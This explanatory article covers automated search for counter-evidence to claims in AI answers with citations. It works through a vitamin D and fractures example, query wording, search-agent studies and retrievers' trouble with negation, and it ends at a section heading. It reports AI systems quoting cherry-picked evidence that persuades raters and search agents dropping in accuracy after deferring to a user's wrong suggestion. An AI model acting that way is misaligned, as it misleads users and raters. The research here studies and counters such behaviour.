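# Retrieving Evidence Against AI Claims to Show Beside the Evidence They Cite

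## One-sided citations and the search for counter-evidence

Counter-evidence retrieval is the automated search of a document collection for passages that give a reason to reject or qualify a claim. It is used in fact-checking, medicine and the study of scientific disputes, and more recently to check the answers of language models that cite sources. Because the same system writes the answer and selects the passages to cite, the reader may see only the evidence in favor, and miss any evidence against the answer in the documents unless someone searches for it.

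Here, a claim is a statement in a model's answer that someone can check against documents. Supporting evidence is a passage that gives reason to believe the claim. Counter-evidence is a passage that gives reason to reject or qualify it. True claims can have counter-evidence too. An effective drug, for example, may well have one or two failed trials. A rater is anyone who judges the answer, whether a paid contractor whose judgments train the model, a tester, or an ordinary user deciding what to do.

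The rater typically sees a question, the claim, and a quotation that the model selected. The rater can use these to check whether the quotation is relevant to the question and whether its wording supports the claim. If there is a link, the rater can also check that the quotation appears in the source. A claim can pass all of these checks and still be false. The source may be mistaken or out of date. It may also be one study among ten, where the other nine contradict the claim, and the rater would see no sign that those nine exist.

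### GopherCite and the limits of a quotation

DeepMind built an early system of this kind, GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a quotation attached (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The system sent the question to Google Search, fed the resulting pages to the model, and prevented invented quotations by constraining the output so that every quotation matched its source word for word.

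Paid raters then judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether the quotation supported it. They were told to mark an answer supported only if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and unsupported if they knew the answer to be false or needed more information. But the model had selected that evidence. The raters' preferences between pairs of answers also trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater will prefer and is used to steer the training of the first. Menick and colleagues deliberately gave this network only what the raters saw, the selected quotation without the rest of the document. GopherCite was therefore rewarded for quotations that convince someone who sees nothing else.

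Raters judged that the system's best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and to 67% of a set that called for explanations. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters marked 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they compared the answers with the benchmark's reference answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The underlying model, which gave no citations, had scored 21.2% by the same comparison.

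The gap is striking, but it doesn't measure how often selective quotations fool people. Many of the failures were odd. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they could see such claims weren't literally true but marked them as supported anyway. Menick and colleagues give an explanation that also applies to ordinary questions. GopherCite has to quote something, and hardly anyone has written a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a false answer with a quotable page has an advantage over a true answer without one.

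They also acknowledged cherry-picking as a limitation they had not solved. A citation to one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other teams failed to replicate it. They suggested adding an adversary, a second agent that selects evidence against the claim, but did not build one. The idea came from a proposal called debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

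Citing web pages has since become routine. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes web search as the de facto standard in products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It scores 3,996 sources from twelve systems on qualities such as accuracy, neutrality and freshness. However, it scores each page separately, so a set of excellent pages that all favor one side would still score well.

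Readers seem to find the mere presence of a citation reassuring. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one, or five, and for some of them the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but the paper reports that they still trusted them more than answers with no citations.

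Participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%, and "checking" meant no more than holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer only about as much as one with no citation. To produce the valid citations, the experimenters ran the chatbot's finished answer through Google and attached the top results, without looking for pages that disagreed. Ding and colleagues measured trust, not accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show how much of that trust was misplaced. The experiment does suggest that most readers won't look for opposing evidence on their own.

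### The steps of a search

A counter-evidence search starts with a finished claim and searches the documents again for evidence against it. The corpus is the collection of documents searched, such as the web, a medical database or a company's files.

A program can search for counter-evidence by using the claim itself as a query, or it can write a disconfirming query, one meant to find evidence that the claim is wrong. For the claim that a supplement prevents fractures, a disconfirming query might be "trial found no effect of supplement on fractures".

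A retriever then pulls passages from the corpus. The standard older method is BM25, a formula that scores each document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 is fast and hard to beat on exact terms, but it does not match "broken hips" in a passage to "fractures" in a query. Dense retrieval handles that case better. A neural network turns the query and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and the retriever returns the passages closest to the query. Either method can also be used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents retrieved for the question. Many cited answers are produced this way, so a counter-evidence search can often reuse the existing retrieval system.

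Retrieved passages are on the topic, but they may support the claim, refute it or be neutral. The next step is to sort them by this relation, called stance. Many systems treat this as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They take the passage as given and test the claim against it.

A rater will read perhaps only two or three passages, so the system ranks the remaining candidates, ideally by the quality of their evidence as well as their relevance, and shows the best ones beside the model's own quotation. Showing opposing passages side by side can create false balance by making both sides look equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one. Confirmation bias may also lead a rater who has already accepted the answer to dismiss the opposing passage.

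Precision and recall measure how well a search for counter-evidence works. Suppose a corpus holds ten passages that oppose a claim. The search returns eight passages that it labels as opposing, and six of those labels are correct. Precision, the share of returned items that are correct, is six out of eight, or 75%. Recall, the share of correct items that the search returned, is six out of ten, or 60%. Low precision wastes the rater's time and can make a sound claim look shaky. Low recall is arguably worse, since the rater still sees mostly one side but now believes that someone has checked for opposing evidence. Recall is also harder to measure, because computing it requires knowing every opposing passage in the corpus.

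### An example: vitamin D and fractures

Suppose a model answers a question about bone health by claiming that vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older adults. It cites *A Pooled Analysis of Vitamin D Dose Requirements for Fracture Prevention* (Bischoff-Ferrari, Willett and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that combines individual records from 11 double-blind randomized trials with 31,022 participants aged 65 or older. The obvious finding to quote is that participants with the highest actual intake, 792 to 2000 international units (IU) a day, had a 30% lower risk of hip fracture. A rater following GopherCite's instructions could fairly mark the claim as plausible and supported.

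The same abstract contains some counter-evidence. Hip fractures were only 10% lower among everyone assigned to vitamin D than among everyone assigned to a control group, and that difference was not statistically significant. Randomization protects this comparison. Grouping people by what they actually took gives up some of that protection, because those who take their pills faithfully may differ from those who don't. The analysis also found no reduction in hip fractures below 792 IU a day.

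Ten years later, *Supplemental Vitamin D and Incident Fractures in Midlife and Older Adults* (LeBoff, Chou and colleagues, 2022) raised a larger problem for the claim. It reported fracture results from VITAL, a trial that randomly assigned 25,871 American adults to 2000 IU of vitamin D a day or a placebo. The two groups were almost exactly the same size, and over a median of 5.3 years, 769 people in the vitamin D group and 782 in the placebo group broke a bone. The hazard ratio, which would be 1 if the two groups had the same fracture rate, was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.08.

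It is tempting to say that the newer trial proves the older analysis wrong. The details make that hard to sustain.

| | Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues, highest-intake group | LeBoff and colleagues (VITAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mean age 80; 47% lived in institutions | Mean age 67; generally healthy |
| Vitamin D per day | 792–2000 IU, median 800 | 2000 IU |
| Calcium | Part of the treatment in the high-dose trials | Not part of the treatment |
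| Low vitamin D at the start (under 20 ng/ml) | 62% of those tested, in nine of the 11 trials and at all intake levels | 12.9% of those tested |
| Hazard ratio for hip fracture | 0.70 (0.58–0.86) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |

The two studies gave different treatments to rather different people. VITAL's estimate for hip fractures is also less precise than the trial's size suggests, because only 113 participants broke a hip. Its confidence interval is just wide enough to include the 30% reduction from the earlier paper. LeBoff and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to people with osteoporosis or to older people in institutions.

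Later reviews have mostly supported VITAL's findings for older adults living at home. *Task Force Issues Draft Recommendation Statement on Vitamin D and Calcium* (U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, 2024) recommended against vitamin D for preventing fractures in postmenopausal women and in men aged 60 and older who live in the community. *Common Bone Health Supplements Do Little to Prevent Fractures, Major Review Finds* (Cassella, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis in *The BMJ* that reached a similar conclusion. *Calcium and vitamin D did little for fractures or falls* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a review of 69 randomized trials with more than 150,000 people that found little benefit for healthy older adults.

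A search on this claim could return all of these documents and more. They oppose it in different ways, so it helps to distinguish three relations between a document and the claim.

A study directly refutes a claim if it tests what the claim asserts, in the people and at the doses the claim covers, and its results contradict the claim. Most people who read the model's sentence at home would take it to mean that a daily vitamin D pill lowers the risk of fracture for a typical older adult. VITAL directly refutes the sentence when it is read that way.

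A qualification still allows a narrower version of the claim. The 2025 review *Calcium Supplementation* cites a trial in which calcium and vitamin D together prevented fractures among nursing-home residents with severe vitamin D deficiency, and contrasts it with the much larger number of community studies that found no such effect. *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures*, a clinical review from 2026, likewise finds the clearest benefit among frail people with low intakes who live in institutions. It attributes much of the apparent conflict between trials to differences in deficiency, calcium, residence, adherence and dosing. Passages like these call for rewriting the claim to name the people who benefit.

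A finding can seem to contradict a claim when it actually answers a different question. LeBoff and colleagues mention an Australian trial in which older women who took 500,000 IU of vitamin D a year had more fractures than those who did not. The trial gives a rater very little information about an ordinary daily pill, but a search for "vitamin D increased fractures" would probably rank it near the top, and a stance classifier could easily label it as refuting. They also cite a more relevant-looking Dutch trial, which found no effect at 400 IU a day. The 2012 meta-analysis also found no benefit at that dose and had already included the Dutch trial among its eleven, so presenting the trial as independent counter-evidence to the meta-analysis would count the same participants twice.

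Labeling all these relations "refuting" would overstate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim. But a system that accepts only direct contradictions would leave out the nursing-home result, which is probably the most useful passage for someone caring for a frail parent. The relation also depends on how the model words its claim. If the model had written that high-dose vitamin D with calcium prevents hip fractures in deficient nursing-home residents, VITAL would count as a different finding rather than a direct refutation.

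## How queries steer a search toward or away from disconfirming evidence

In a search for counter-evidence, the wording of the query affects which side of the question the results represent. People often word their queries to fit what they already think, mostly without meaning to. Some language models that write their own queries do much the same once a user has suggested an answer.

### How people phrase their searches

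Psychologists described this habit before search engines existed. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples, to which an experimenter answered yes or no. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 hears yes both times and is no closer to the rule. Trying 1, 2, 5 would also get a yes and show that the guess was wrong.

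*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Wason's results before testing language models on the same game. Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 eventually did. Those six had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that did not fit their own guess for every triple that did. Participants whose first announcement was wrong had proposed an average of 0.24.

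Proposing cases that fit one's guess is called the positive test strategy. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that it is often sensible and need not be a bias. If the hidden rule had been "numbers that go up by two and stay below 20", a positive test such as 20, 22, 24 would have got a no and exposed the mistake. The strategy fails in Wason's game because the rule is broader than almost any guess.

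Online search adds a difficulty absent from Wason's game, where the experimenter truthfully said whether each triple fit the rule. A search engine returns the pages that best match the query's wording, so a query like "vitamin D prevents fractures" is a positive test that favors pages agreeing with the claim.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how queries steer a search toward or away from disconfirming evidence, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine, gas prices and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for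 the economic effects of coronavirus. The lean correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs (r between 0.13 and 0.24). The correlation was stronger, 0.34, when 713 other people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had chosen their search terms to confirm what they believed.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned search, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and up to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The search terms alone don't seem to explain this, because beliefs didn't differ when 251 people saw identical results under different supposed search terms. The search also affected a real choice in a Dutch lab study of 346 students, where 52%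 of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

Asking people to correct for this themselves helped only a little. After a second search, people's final beliefs were as closely related to their initial ones as after a single search, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people to imagine the opposite search beforehand roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups. Changing the search results had a larger effect. One version of the search engine alternated results for the person's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". This shifted beliefs, and people rated the mixed list as no less useful or relevant than the ordinary one. But these studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate, and Leung and Urminsky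 expect smaller effects on topics where people hold strong views.

Other studies disagree about whether searching helps at all. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports that online search reduced belief in misinformation on average, whatever goal the searchers were given. The largest reduction was among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for confirmation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, by contrast, reports that searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading news story as true, and 7.2 points more likely to rate a true one as true. The two studies did not record the same things, so I can only guess why their results differ. The corpus probably accounts for some of the difference, because where most pages reject a claim, even a slanted query will turn up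 the rejection.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as whether the government should forgive student debt, and to make at least three queries. Each person used either a list-style search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without source references. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, chosen to balance the two sides. The researchers labeled every query by whether it agreed with or went against the person's prior attitude. The share that agreed exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with references. People wrote longer and more opinionated queries to the chatbot than to the search engine, which may explain the gap.

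In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that supported their view and others one that opposed it. The difference rose to 42.9% with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 15.6% with the neutral one. With the opposing chatbot it was 12.3%, which was not significantly lower than with the neutral one. A rater who already accepts a model's answer, and checks it by asking the same model follow-up questions, is much like the people with the agreeable chatbot. The effect on people's essays was less clear. In the first experiment, essays leaned toward the writer's prior attitude by about 35% in all three groups, regardless of how slanted the queries had been.

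### Search agents that start from a wrong answer

When a model runs a search, it writes the queries, decides which results to open and chooses when to stop. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens to each step when the user suggests a wrong answer at the start.

The experiment on confirmation bias used 200 small fictional worlds, built so that models couldn't rely on memory and the experimenters knew which answer each document supported. A typical question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, a work that doesn't exist. Three documents, written as firsthand records from the time, name the right author. Three later records name a wrong one, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. The model has a keyword search that returns up to three titles with snippets, and a second tool that opens a document in full. It can make eight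 calls in total. In the control condition, the user only asks the question. In the other condition, the user also says they believe the wrong author is the answer but aren't sure, and asks the model to check.

That one sentence lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. Five other models lost between 15 and 42 points. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. The table gives results for the six models that lost accuracy and for Sonnet 4.6. Arrows run from the control condition to the wrong-suggestion condition, and the last two columns show how much two added instructions changed accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

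| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence appeared in results | Model opened it | Wrong author named after opening it | "Seek disconfirming" | "Read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% | +23.0 | +1.5 |
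| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% | not tested | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The models went wrong at different points, and the two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, mostly went wrong by failing to retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, up from 14% in the control condition, and the share of its searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. Sol never named the wrong author after opening a document that named the right one.

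Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found and opened it nearly as often as before, but gave the wrong author more often. Better queries would do little for these three, because they make the error after the search.

Part of the retrieval failure may come from Xiao and Yu's search tool, which matches keywords. Any query containing the wrong author's name retrieves documents containing that name, whatever the model was trying to find. The loss may also reflect deference to the user more than confirmation bias. When the models stated their own hypothesis before searching, their accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's change, a gain, was statistically significant. Those hypotheses differed in content from the user's suggestion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who proposed the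 hypothesis. Still, it seems wise to give a search agent the claim as a statement to test, without adding that the user believes it.

The two instructions were each a single sentence in the system prompt. "Seek disconfirming" told the model to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. "Read both sides" told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. "Seek disconfirming" worked well for four of the six models tested, though in different ways. For Sol, counter-evidence appeared in the results 39.5 points more often and accuracy rose by 40.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, but it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction must have changed what the model did with documents it was already reading.

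MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't explain why. The instruction may have lowered accuracy because it also applies when the leading hypothesis is right. Each world holds three documents for the wrong author, so a model that has found the right answer and then looks for evidence against it will find some. The same could happen with true claims in a real corpus. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and their documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, are far easier to read than a clinical trial report.

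Their other experiments concern what the agent has already seen. In one, the first page of results always held the same three documents, and only the order of the right and wrong ones changed. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with reliable data. When the models were given all the evidence in full instead of searching for it, the order made a detectable difference to only one of ten. In another experiment, the agent began with a record of ten earlier steps in an unproductive search. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral steps. Most other models showed smaller drops. A counter-evidence search that continues from the transcript of the original, supportive search could have the same problem, which starting in a fresh context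 would avoid.

### The number game played by models

Jhaveri and colleagues tested models without documents by having them play Wason's game. Each of eleven model set-ups played 80 rounds, with up to 45 tests per round. Every set-up proposed more triples that fitted its current guess at the rule than triples that did not. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that tried to disprove their guesses more often tended to succeed more often.

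Jhaveri and colleagues then borrowed two remedies from research on people. One prompt told the model to try a triple with the opposite of some property of its last one. The other asked it to find two rules, the hidden rule and its complement, so that a "no" counted as evidence for the second rule. They report that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the averages for the six set-ups that reason at length before answering. For the other five, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

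After Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the tests it had produced under the "opposites" prompt, the model kept some of the change without the prompt and did better at the game. It also recovered better from wrong answers in mathematics, solving 60% of AIME 2025 problems within five retries, compared with 33% before. The gains for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, were too small to be statistically significant.

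The results show that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, have a tendency in how they choose tests and that a prompt can change it. Because every test in the game gets a truthful reply, the results don't show that a disconfirming query will find anything in a real corpus.

### Four ways to write a disconfirming query

There are four common ways to turn a claim into a query that might bring back evidence against it. For the claim that vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older adults, they could look like this:

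| Strategy | Example query |
|---|---|
| Negate the claim | vitamin D supplements do not prevent fractures in older adults |
| Search for the rival answer | calcium with vitamin D compared with vitamin D alone, fractures in nursing homes |
| Ask for failed replications or harms | large randomized trial vitamin D versus placebo no significant difference in fractures |
| Put the draft answer in the query | Do vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older adults? Yes, they cut hip fractures by 30% |

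The simplest way to search for disconfirming evidence is to negate the claim, which a program can do without knowing the subject. But the negated query shares nearly all its words with the original. BM25 gives "not" almost no weight because so many documents contain it, and dense retrievers often place a sentence close to its negation, so the search may return mostly the same pages. Researchers also seldom word a negative finding as the negation of a claim. They are more likely to write that the risk did not differ significantly from placebo.

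A query for the rival answer avoids negation, but a person or model has to identify the rival first. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, the query would contain the other author's name. This approach works best when only one answer can be right, because evidence for one is then evidence against the other. It is harder to apply to vitamin D, because a trial showing that exercise prevents fractures is no reason to doubt that vitamin D does too. The useful rival here is another explanation of the same result, such as that the benefit comes from combining vitamin D with calcium in people who are deficient. A query for that explanation would probably find the nursing-home studies, which qualify the claim.

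Searching for failed replications or harms means using words likely to appear in negative studies. The example query will probably find VITAL, the large trial that found no reduction in fractures. A query about harms is riskier because it could return the trial of a single, very large yearly dose.

A query for disconfirming evidence is as slanted as the one it is meant to balance. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study, people who searched for health benefits afterwards rated caffeine at 5.06 on average, those who searched for both benefits and risks at 4.43, and those who searched for risks at 3.51, with higher scores being more favorable. Passages found with a disconfirming query belong beside the supporting evidence, but their number is a poor measure of how the evidence as a whole divides.

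The fourth strategy searches again with the question and the draft answer together, without asking for opposing evidence, to try to find pages that discuss that particular answer. It suits answers that are names, dates or numbers. Adding "30%" to the vitamin D query could return the 2012 meta-analysis and later papers that dispute its figure, whereas adding only "yes" would mostly return pages that agree.

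### CounterRefine: searching again with the draft answer

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a system built around the fourth strategy. The system first answers a short factual question from up to five web snippets. It then searches with the original question and with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about a person, place, date or number, it also searches for the draft answer alone. A model reads all the snippets and either keeps the draft or revises it, quoting evidence for any change. Fixed rules then reject revisions that are the wrong type of answer or share no key words with the quoted evidence.

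One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the system's draft answer was Collin Roesler. Searching with that name brought up a list of winners, which showed Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the system corrected its answer. This positive test worked, much as Klayman and Ha would have predicted, because a page about the award's winners can contradict a wrong name.

On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions with short, undisputed answers, CounterRefine raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the Claude run, it changed 5.6% of the answers, including 180 that went from wrong to right and 8 that went from right to wrong. The new errors often came from evidence about a closely related fact. For example, when asked who appointed a Chief Justice of India in 1977, the system changed its answer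 from the president, who made the appointment, to the prime minister, whose government was behind it.

The comparison is with the same system stopped after its first answer, so it shows only that the second stage helps as a whole. That stage includes extra searches, extra snippets, another model call and the checking rules. Huang and Deng tried to separate the effects of these parts on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. A second pass that used only the original question scored the same as the full system, at 76.0% with one model and 71.7% with the other.

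Putting the draft in the query may have an effect that would be hard to detect in this version of HotpotQA. Each question comes with about ten paragraphs, and the first pass already keeps up to ten, so a better query could retrieve almost nothing new. A second pass on SimpleQA with only the original question would settle whether the draft matters, but that test is missing.

### FVA-RAG: searching for evidence against the draft

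*FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) tries to refute its own draft answer. After the system retrieves passages and writes the draft, a model writes "kill queries" to find negations, retractions and authoritative refutations. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model scores how strongly each passage found by these queries contradicts the draft. If any passage scores 0.5 or more, the system discards the draft and writes a new answer from both sets of passages.

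Ravishankara tested it on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, using two collections of web snippets saved in advance. The second collection held more counter-evidence.

| System | Accuracy, standard collection | Accuracy, collection with more counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CRAG | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Self-RAG and CRAG are earlier methods that also check retrieved evidence, but they don't search specifically for opposing passages. All three systems used GPT-4o and had the same limits on retrieval, so a stronger model or more retrieval can't explain the difference. However, Ravishankara recreated the two baselines by prompting GPT-4o to follow their steps, whereas the original Self-RAG uses a model trained for the task.

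The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the kill queries, because FVA-RAG adds an NLI check and a rewriting prompt with an instruction to answer conservatively when the evidence is thin. On a benchmark full of popular myths, caution alone could raise the score. Running ordinary queries with the same check and prompt would show how much the kill queries contribute, but Ravishankara reports no such test.

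With the collection that held more counter-evidence, FVA-RAG rejected 239 drafts instead of 200 but answered only two more questions correctly. TruthfulQA's misleading questions favor the method, but a system that rejects a draft over a single contradicting passage could do more harm on ordinary claims, most of which may be true.

Both papers score the final answer, but neither measures how many of the opposing passages in the corpus its queries found, or how many of the passages they returned opposed the draft. Those numbers are more useful than answer scores for showing counter-evidence to a rater. Measuring them would require running different queries against the same corpus, with the same number of results for each, and labeling the stance of every passage returned.

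### When the system rewrites the query

Many RAG systems have a model rewrite each query to match documents better, so a carefully worded query may not reach the retriever unchanged. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". That helps a person who has searched too narrowly, but the same step could turn a disconfirming query back into a neutral one. Bing didn't broaden queries consistently, and a slanted search about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs.

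Rewriting a query can also change how strongly a retriever favors documents for their superficial features. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six dense retrievers on pairs of documents that contained the same answer but differed in one such feature. The retrievers tended to favor documents that were shorter, gave the answer early, repeated the query's wording or mentioned the main name more often. Having a model rephrase the query reduced the average measured bias by 54%.

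Much of that improvement seems to be noise. Rephrasing made the retrievers' scores more variable, which weakens the statistical evidence of a preference without necessarily removing the preference itself. Goyal and colleagues then used 250 harder pairs, in which one document had all the attractive features but no answer and the other had the answer buried in unrelated text. With the original queries, a retriever called CoCoDR scored the document with the answer higher in 2.0% of pairs. Rephrasing raised this to 3.6%. HyDE, which has a model write an imaginary passage answering the question and then searches for text resembling it, raised it to 20.0%. The other two retrievers in this test stayed at 4.0% or below with HyDE.

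Counter-evidence is often in this kind of unattractive place, as when a null result appears late in a long review. A system could use HyDE to look for it by having a model write the abstract of an imaginary trial in which vitamin D failed to prevent fractures, then searching for real abstracts that resemble it. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this. Both documents in each of their main pairs give the same answer, so the experiment can't show whether any kind of rewriting retrieves more passages that oppose a claim.

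## Why retrievers miss contradicting passages, and retrievers designed to find them

A disconfirming query helps only if the retriever ranks opposing passages high enough for someone to see them. Suppose thirty pages in a corpus repeat a claim, three on the same topic contradict it, and a rater will read only two or three pages in total. A dense retriever may ignore stance and score agreeing and disagreeing pages almost equally, so the more numerous side fills the list. It may also give higher scores to passages that name a familiar answer, which puts pages that name a different one at a disadvantage.

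### Why a sentence and its negation lie close together

Most dense retrievers are bi-encoders, which means that the network never reads the query and a passage together. The retriever only compares their finished vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pulls each query toward a passage that answers it and pushes it away from other passages. Most of these other passages are on different topics, so a network can do well in training by learning little more than how to match topics.

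A claim and its negation are about the same topic and answer the same questions, so a negated query can return mostly the same pages as the original. Changing a number has much the same effect as adding a "not". *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 40 documents in ten groups of four. The documents in each group were nearly identical but gave different values, such as the dose at which a cancer drug takes effect. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.977. Embedding search picked the right document of the four 20% of the time, slightly less often than a random pick would.

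Because of this closeness, a search for the claim will usually also return passages that contradict it if the list of results is long enough. But if the list is short and many pages agree with the claim, those pages can fill it and leave out the contradicting passages.

### NevIR: choosing between two documents that differ by a negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) was the first large test of this problem in neural retrievers. It has 2,556 pairs of documents that differ only in a negation or its scope, with two queries per pair. In one pair, steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada" according to the first document, and throughout the Americas according to the second. One query is for the countries that did not replace nickel, and the other is for those that did. A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for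 both queries.

Random ranking would score 25%. A retriever that ignores the negation picks the same document both times and scores zero, which is why most of the 2023 systems did worse than chance. No bi-encoder reached 12%. Three people each tried ten pairs and got them all right.

Cross-encoders did better. They process the query and the passage together, which lets them account for how a "not" in one affects the other. This is far too slow for a whole corpus, so in practice they rerank a short list that a faster retriever has already found. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer systems, including language models that read a list of passages and rank them.

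| Type of system | Best score in 2023 | Best newer system in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned keyword weights | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Bi-encoder | 11.1% | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| One vector per word piece (ColBERT) | 19.7% | none added |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% (a Jina reranker) |
| Language model as reranker | not tested | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

All of these models are now old, and the trend suggests that current language models would score higher as rerankers. The 2025 results for bi-encoders were less encouraging. GritLM scored highest but was an outlier, and the next best, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored 22.6%, which is below chance.

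Training a bi-encoder on NevIR's examples raised its NevIR score from 11% to about 50%, but made it worse at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of real web queries, its score for placing a relevant passage near the top fell to 0.06 out of 1. It sometimes ranked passages about other well-known people above passages about the person in the query. A version from earlier in training scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The improvement on NevIR also didn't carry over to queries that exclude something, such as "flowers besides tulips", except in the one cross-encoder that van den Elsen and colleagues trained.

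NevIR is a weak test of BM25. The people who wrote its queries could not use words found in only one of the two documents, so a system that counts words had almost nothing to tell them apart by. TF-IDF, a close relative of BM25, scored 2% for that reason. NevIR also compares only two documents at a time. Weller and colleagues note that ignoring negation may do little harm in the first stage of a search, where the aim is to collect everything on the topic for later sorting.

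### Coverage Under Contradiction: the same test inside a corpus

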